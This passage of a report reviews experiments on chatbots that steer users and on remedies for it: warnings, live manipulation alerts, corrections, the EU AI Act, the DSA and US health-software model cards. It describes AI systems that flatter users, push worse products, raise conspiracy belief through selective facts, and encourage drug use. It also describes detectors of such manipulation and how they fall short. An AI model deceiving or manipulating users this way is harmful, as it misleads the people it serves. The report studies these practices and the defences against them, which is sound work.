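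In the writing experiments, by contrast, brief warnings made no measurable difference. The wording may matter, because this warning mentioned motives and one-sided evidence as well as errors. The setting may also matter, because people in a political conversation can recognise an argument and answer it, but people who accept half a sentence from autocomplete may not feel that anyone is arguing with them. Participants also read this warning just before they talked to the chatbot, whereas people tend to stop reading a notice they see every day.

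Some participants in the second experiment also learned which side the chatbot would take. This more specific warning reduced movement by 3.5 points, compared with 3.2 for the general one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But in the earlier search experiments, adding labels that showed which candidate each result favoured protected people more than a banner alone. A chatbot that argues openly reveals its side in its first reply, so naming that side adds little. A specific warning is more useful for a ranking or a product description, where the slant is harder to see.

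### Resisting a chatbot that is right

A warning can also make people resist true claims. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, studied 2,144 Americans who disagreed with the consensus among academic economists on at least one of six questions. Some believed, for example, that tax cuts pay for themselves. Participants had a short conversation with ChatGPT, which had instructions to persuade them of the consensus view while remaining truthful.

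Before the conversation, some people read a warning that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party they opposed. A stronger version added a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party. Without any warning, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. After the stronger warning, it fell by 0.86 points, or 28% less, and 22% of people abandoned the misconception entirely, compared with 34% without a warning.

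People who read the stronger warning wrote and argued more with the chatbot. That would be a good response to a slanted chatbot, but here it helped them keep a mistaken belief. Both warnings about the opposing party had more effect than a vaguer message about biases that AI companies try to correct. The party warnings may have worked more by appealing to party loyalty than by informing people.

Orchinik and Rand tested their warning only on chatbots instructed to persuade people on questions with reasonable arguments on both sides, so their experiments can't show whether the warning would also lead people to reject accurate advice. To find out, researchers would have to give the same warning to people using a slanted chatbot and people using an honest one, and check whether it reduced only the slanted chatbot's influence.

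### A dog that barks at manipulation

An alert during the conversation could avoid this problem by pointing to particular replies. In *AI Watchdog*, Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2026) had 150 Americans use a chatbot to plan a trip to Paris and research a work presentation. In ten of its 28 replies, the chatbot followed instructions to manipulate the user, for example by flattering them or warmly praising a hotel that cost more and had worse ratings than the alternative.

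Some participants read a briefing about such tactics beforehand, and half of these also wrote a manipulative message. For others, a cartoon dog beside the chat barked when a separate model flagged a reply as possibly manipulative. The dog then asked a question about the reply. Some participants could dismiss the question, and others had to answer it in writing.

| | Manipulative suggestions that people followed | Manipulative replies that people flagged |
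|---|---|---|
| No warning | 71.7% | 3.7% |
| Briefing | 60.0% | 10.0% |
| Briefing and writing exercise | 59.3% | 10.7% |
| Live alert, dismissable | 53.7% | 4.3% |
| Live alert, written answer required | 63.0% | 0.7% |

Only the dismissable alert did significantly better than no warning. With it, 13% of people chose the worse hotel, compared with 50% without a warning. Yet people who saw the alert did not flag significantly more replies or report more manipulation afterwards. They may have seen little point in flagging a reply when the alert had already warned them about it, or they may have reconsidered the hotel without deciding that the chatbot was manipulating them. Conversely, Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite an experiment in which shoppers who correctly noticed the steering still often chose the promoted product. Asking people whether they noticed manipulation is therefore a poor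 test of whether a warning works.

Each group had only 30 people, so the experiment can't show that a dismissable alert is better than a briefing or an alert that requires an answer. The dog also barked at about four of the 18 ordinary replies in each dismissable-alert session. With a real chatbot, most barks would probably be false alarms, and users might learn to ignore them.

Smith and colleagues used an interface that warned people about a manipulative chatbot. To avoid false alarms, they gave the interface the chatbot's own plan, which listed the tactic and hidden aim behind each reply. After the third reply, the interface displayed a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. It then tagged the replies that used a tactic, and users could click to see the suspicious phrase, how it worked and the aim it might serve. Among 488 people seeking advice, those without the interface moved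 15.3 points towards a harmful belief on a 100-point scale, compared with 3.3 points for those with it.

This interface showed people almost everything a disclosure could, including which words to distrust and why. The result shows how well disclosure might work with perfect information, but users of a real chatbot don't have that information. When the team asked a language model to find the tactics from the text alone, it agreed barely more often than chance with two human annotators, who agreed with each other only moderately. The experiment also didn't test the detailed tags separately from the blunt notice that the chatbot could be manipulative, and the notice may have caused much of the effect.

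### Correcting a belief afterwards

A correction can help people who were not warned in time. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a chatbot that argued for or against it. The first experiment had 1,092 participants and used a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards. When the chatbot argued for the theory, belief in the theory rose by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale. Participants rated the chatbot as about equally unbiased whichever side it took.

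A second chatbot then told the people who had been misled what had happened and rebutted each false claim. Their belief fell by 19.2 points, to nearly 6 points below its level before the experiment. The pattern was the same with the ordinary version of GPT-4o, though belief ended less far below its starting level.

The correction came immediately and addressed the exact claims each person had read. A company that discovered a problem months later would have to work out whom its chatbot had misled and about what. Some participants may also have lowered their ratings because they had just learned that the researchers had tricked them. Evidence that such conversations have longer-lasting effects is mixed. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) found that talking with a chatbot reduced conspiracy beliefs in the days after the attempted assassination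 of Donald Trump and the killing of Charlie Kirk. One to two months later, only some analyses found less belief in different conspiracy theories.

Rebutting false claims also does little against a chatbot that misleads people with true ones. Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate information, and it still raised belief in the conspiracy theories by 4.6 points, partly by selecting suggestive facts and leaving out their context. A correction would have to supply that context. But the instruction to be accurate did cut the chatbot's effect by roughly two-thirds, without requiring users to notice or correct anything.

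### Doctors who trust their software

Evidence from professionals only partly supports the conclusion that disclosure fails to protect them when they trust a source. In experiments, many clinicians followed wrong advice from an AI, even with training or explanations. But training and explanations differ from being told that someone with a stake in the decision paid for the advice. The coin-jar experiment used students, and the tests of literacy lessons, live alerts and corrections used members of the public.

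A direct test of disclosed sponsorship suggests the opposite. Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues (2012), in *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures*, gave 269 American physicians summaries of invented drug trials. The odds that a physician would be willing to prescribe a drug were about half as high when a drug company had funded the trial as when the government's National Institutes of Health had. The physicians noticed the disclosure, understood it and acted on it, but they marked down rigorous trials about as much as weak ones.

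Doctors judging a trial summary expect to look for bias, and the funder's name tells them which way it might run. They might discount a software alert much less with a patient in the room, when they may have two minutes to decide and the software has been right all week, but that is an inference. The trial that placed traffic-light signals beside ChatGPT's recommendations suggests that specific, timely warnings can help physicians, although those warnings were about errors, not sponsorship.

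The opioid case can't show whether disclosure protects people either, because Practice Fusion never told doctors that Purdue had paid for the pain alert. If it had, many doctors might have ignored the alert, or the two companies might never have made the deal, since Purdue would have had much less reason to pay for an alert that carried its name. Loewenstein and colleagues cite research on public disclosure rules, such as health and safety warnings, which found that the rules help more often by changing how those who must disclose behave than by changing how readers behave.

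## Laws that ban manipulation or require disclosure

A company that profits from steering its users has little reason to tell them, so whether they find out may depend on the law. In the European Union, the AI Act bans the most harmful manipulation by AI and requires chatbots to identify themselves as software. The Digital Services Act (DSA) covers online platforms and how they rank their feeds. In the United States, a federal rule requires certified health software to show doctors information about the predictive tools it contains.

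### The ban in Article 5

Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act forbids companies to sell or use AI systems that employ subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the techniques materially distort people's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision, and lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. That decision must also cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to.

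The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explain how regulators should interpret each condition of the ban, although courts don't have to agree. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so the Commission wants regulators to interpret the ban narrowly.

Subliminal techniques work outside conscious awareness, like an image that flashes past too quickly to notice. *Manipulation and the AI Act* argues that it would be hard to prove that a chatbot uses them, because people consciously read what it writes. But the Commission also counts misdirection as a subliminal technique, where drawing attention to some content makes people miss the rest. A regulator could argue that selective framing does this.

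A technique is purposefully manipulative if it is designed to undermine free choice, or objectively aims to, often by exploiting people's biases or weaknesses. *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* (2026) objects that the word "purposefully" attributes a guilty mind to a statistical process. The European Commission avoids part of this problem by including techniques that a system learned without anyone intending it, for instance because its training rewarded users' approval. The ban would probably apply if a company released the therapy chatbot that Williams and colleagues trained, which encouraged drug use among its most susceptible users. The ban would not cover incidental manipulation if the company had taken suitable precautions.

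Deceptive techniques present false or misleading information. While subliminal techniques are hidden by nature, the ban can also cover manipulative and deceptive techniques that people notice but can't resist. It could therefore apply to a companion chatbot that openly exploits a user's loneliness.

Influence counts as material distortion only if it substantially reduces people's ability to decide for themselves. Regulators normally consider how an average member of the affected group would react, but they can look at one person if the manipulation was personalised. They don't have to prove that anyone's behaviour changed, which matters because the people affected often can't say what they would otherwise have chosen. A plausible causal link is enough, and regulators can support it with scientific evidence.

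The harm can be physical, psychological or financial. Regulators should consider how severe and lasting it is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. Bruises and passing discomfort usually don't count. The ban also doesn't apply in one of the Commission's examples, where a chatbot uses subliminal techniques to help people quit smoking.

### Fracking, novels and opioids

The table applies these conditions to three cases like those in earlier sections. The answers are predictions based on the guidelines.

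| | Writing assistant slanted on a political issue | Shopping chatbot covertly promoting a product | AI prescribing alert shaped by a drug company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a banned technique | Probably | Probably | Probably |
| Substantially impairs an informed decision | Doubtful | Probably | Arguable |
| Leads to a different decision | Unclear | For many shoppers | For a few patients |
| Significant harm | Probably not | Not for a novel, but possible for an investment | Probably |
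| Banned | Probably not | Only for harmful products | Possibly |

The European Commission says that interfering with how people form opinions can count as distortion, but a regulator might consider the shift that slanted autocomplete caused in the 2026 experiments too small to count. Someone who becomes slightly more favourable to fracking has also suffered no obvious harm. An assistant that influenced millions of voters could harm society, and the Commission takes scale into account, but it says that the effects on individuals must be significant in every case.

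The persuasive eBook chatbot would probably meet every condition except harm, because choosing one popular novel over another does little harm. A chatbot that steered people into a fraudulent investment would meet the harm condition as well. The Commission says that advertising is not manipulative in itself, but that a system is manipulative if it secretly reads shoppers' emotions and offers them higher prices when they are most likely to buy.

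European consumer law is more likely to apply to the eBook chatbot. It bans misleading practices and omissions that could change what an average consumer buys, even if they cause no significant harm. The EU's highest court has ruled that accurate information can mislead if a seller presents it in a distorting way. A regulator could therefore challenge a chatbot that mentions slow pacing only for unsponsored books. Consumer law would not cover the political writing assistant, though, because it applies only to commercial practices.

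Practice Fusion's pain alert followed fixed rules, so it probably wouldn't count as an AI system, though an alert that had learned to favour a sponsor would. The ban also covers harm to someone other than the person manipulated, so a patient's addiction would count even though the alert influenced the doctor. The company's best defence would be that its alert almost never changed a prescription. A regulator could reply that such an alert appears often and that opioid addiction is serious.

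*Beyond Accuracy* (2025) argues that the ban will very likely miss systems whose output is accurate but misleading, partly because the ban requires proof of a manipulative purpose. Courts would not always need that proof if they follow the Commission, which says that a distorting effect can be enough without intent. But the ban also requires significant harm, and that requirement excludes most of the steering that experiments have measured.

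There are good reasons for that requirement. A fine of 7% of turnover would be far out of proportion to a slanted book recommendation, and companies need to know what the law allows, even though philosophers disagree about where persuasion ends and manipulation begins. Lawmakers could instead combine a lower threshold with smaller penalties, roughly as consumer law already does for shoppers. No such law protects people from covert political persuasion that does each of them little harm.

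### What applies now

The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed some of the AI Act's requirements, as described in Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The dates below come from the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

| Rule | Start date |
|---|---|
| Ban on harmful manipulation (Article 5) | 2 February 2025, with enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
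| Chatbots must identify themselves as AI (Article 50) | 2 August 2026 |
| AI-generated content must carry a machine-readable mark (Article 50) | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
| Human oversight of high-risk systems (Article 14) | 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |

No authority appears to have announced a case under the manipulation ban. The Act's first enforcement test instead concerned incidents at AI laboratories, according to Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Four months is a short time to build a case, especially when the banned conduct is so hard to detect. National authorities can act on their own initiative or after a complaint from anyone affected. *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (McNeil, 2026) reported that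 the EU's AI Office is adding 38 people to monitor AI companies and that the Commission includes "harmful manipulation" among the systemic risks the rules address.

### A notice that says only "AI"

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with an AI by the time the conversation starts. One prominent notice is usually enough, but a sentence in the terms of use is not, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026). Chatbots that give health, financial or legal advice, or that users may become attached to, will probably have to repeat the notice. Companies that break the rule face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover.

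The notice doesn't have to mention sponsorship or bias. A shopping chatbot can therefore satisfy Article 50 without revealing that a publisher paid for its recommendation, although consumer law may still require that disclosure. The Commission also expects an AI agent that makes bookings or negotiates for someone to disclose whom it is acting for.

Many of the systems in earlier sections don't need a notice. The European Commission excludes recommender systems, text autocomplete and decision-support software that shows a result but doesn't let the user interact with it. These exclusions would cover both the slanted writing assistant and an AI version of the pain alert. The Commission also exempts diagnostic chatbots meant only for properly trained health professionals, on the grounds that such users obviously know they are using AI.

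These exemptions make sense if the aim is to stop people from mistaking software for a human, which a notice can do easily. But the Commission also wants the notice to keep people from relying too much on AI. The evidence gives little reason to expect that, since labeling texts as AI-generated did not make them measurably less persuasive in the experiment by Gallegos and colleagues.

Article 14 deals with over-reliance more directly. It requires companies to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly and remain aware of automation bias. Regulated products, including many medical devices, have until August 2028 to comply. The requirement could help if companies show doctors which recommendations are doubtful. It will probably achieve little if they only add a paragraph about automation bias to the manual, since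 even physicians trained in AI followed wrong advice.

### Feeds, auditors and TikTok

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires online platforms to explain the main factors in their rankings and forbids them to design interfaces that deceive or manipulate users. The ban applies even if the design causes no significant harm. The largest platforms and search engines must also offer a feed that isn't based on profiling, assess and reduce the risks they pose to society, and undergo an independent audit every year.

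The evidence on feeds suggests that the duties to disclose ranking factors and to offer a different feed have limits. A list of ranking factors might show that a feed favours popular posts without showing that this gives the feed a political lean. The right to a different feed may come too late for people who have used the usual one for years, because people keep following accounts that an algorithm introduced them to, as some did on X.

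Nineteen companies published the first audit reports at the end of 2024. DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) reports that the auditors seemed reluctant to assess risks to society, especially those from recommender systems. Its later analysis, *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025), explains that auditors mostly checked whether companies had documented the risks and linked them to countermeasures. Only X received any negative opinions on these duties. Auditors declined to give an opinion for four companies already under investigation by the Commission.

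The overall results look stricter, since every first-year report except Wikipedia's included at least one negative conclusion, according to Gjorgjiev (2026). But only 11% of individual opinions were negative in the first year and 6% in the second, according to the audit firm KPMG's *2024/2025 Digital Services Act Audit Report Analysis* (2026). The drop may not mean that feeds have improved. Companies pay their own auditors, and in the first year the companies and auditors each developed their own definitions and methods, which makes the results hard to compare, according to Tech Policy Press' *From Ambiguity to Accountability*.

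Researchers outside the companies may find out more through the DSA, which gives vetted researchers a right to request data from the largest platforms. Gjorgjiev lists the adoption of detailed rules for these requests among the main developments of 2025. The data could show who received slanted posts, but not whether the posts changed anyone's mind.

The Commission's own investigations have come closer to addressing manipulation than the audits have. In February 2026, it reached the preliminary view that TikTok's endless scrolling could put users into "autopilot mode" (Stokel-Walker, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*, 2026). In July, it found that Instagram and Facebook also broke the DSA through addictive features, including personalised recommendations (MediaPost, *EU Commission Report Finds Instagram, Facebook Violate Digital Services Act*, 2026).

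In November, the Commission accused TikTok of leading people into "rabbit holes" of videos about sadness, self-harm and body image through its "For You" feed. Officials described this as the first time EU regulators had directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommendations (Martin, 2026, *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'*). The findings are preliminary, and TikTok calls them "fundamentally inaccurate". A final decision could bring a fine of up to 6% of TikTok's annual revenue.

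The Commission wants TikTok to stop relying on viewing time and give more weight to what users say they want (Chan, 2026, *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*). In the earlier example of the video app, this would weaken the incentive to change users' tastes. But the TikTok case concerns compulsive use and mental health, not covert changes in political opinion. A feed that keeps people watching on autopilot may bypass their judgement without changing their beliefs.

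### What American doctors can look up

In late 2023, the US government finalised a rule about predictive tools, including AI, that come with certified health software. Developers must supply 31 facts about each tool, including who developed and funded it and how they built, tested and maintain it. According to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024), doctors must be able to read this information in plain language, on the screen or through a link. Certified software is used in more than 96% of hospitals and by 78% of office-based physicians, as reported in Healthcare Finance News' *HHS finalizes interoperability, algorithm transparency final rule*.

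A line naming the funder could have exposed Purdue's role in the pain alert. But the software's developer supplies that information, and Practice Fusion, which developed the alert, concealed the scheme even from prosecutors. Even if the developer names the funder, a busy doctor may not click on the link to find out. Hospitals have more time to compare tools before they buy one, so they may benefit more from the rule than individual doctors.

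In January 2026, the government proposed removing these "model card" requirements as part of HTI-5, a larger deregulation that would abolish 34 of the 60 certification criteria and revise seven. ONC, the federal office that runs the certification programme, says on its page *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* that the changes would reduce costs for developers and healthcare providers. The office also argues that nobody has shown that the model cards are clinically useful, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*.

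In a letter about the proposal, the California Attorney General's Office (2026) compares the model cards to nutrition labels. The comparison suggests why the cards' usefulness is hard to demonstrate. A food company may change a recipe because it has to print the amount of salt, even if few shoppers read the label. Model cards might similarly lead developers to change their products, and a study of how often doctors open the cards would miss that benefit. The government is right that evidence is lacking, but the requirement had applied to developers only since the end of 2024, so there had been little time to collect any.

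HTI-5 was still a proposal in August 2026, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026). The article opposes removing the existing duty because that would weaken oversight of clinical AI. The duty remains until the government issues a final rule. The change to decision-support tools would take effect on the date of that rule, as ONC's *HTI-5 Proposed Rule Chart* shows, while some other changes would wait until January 2027.
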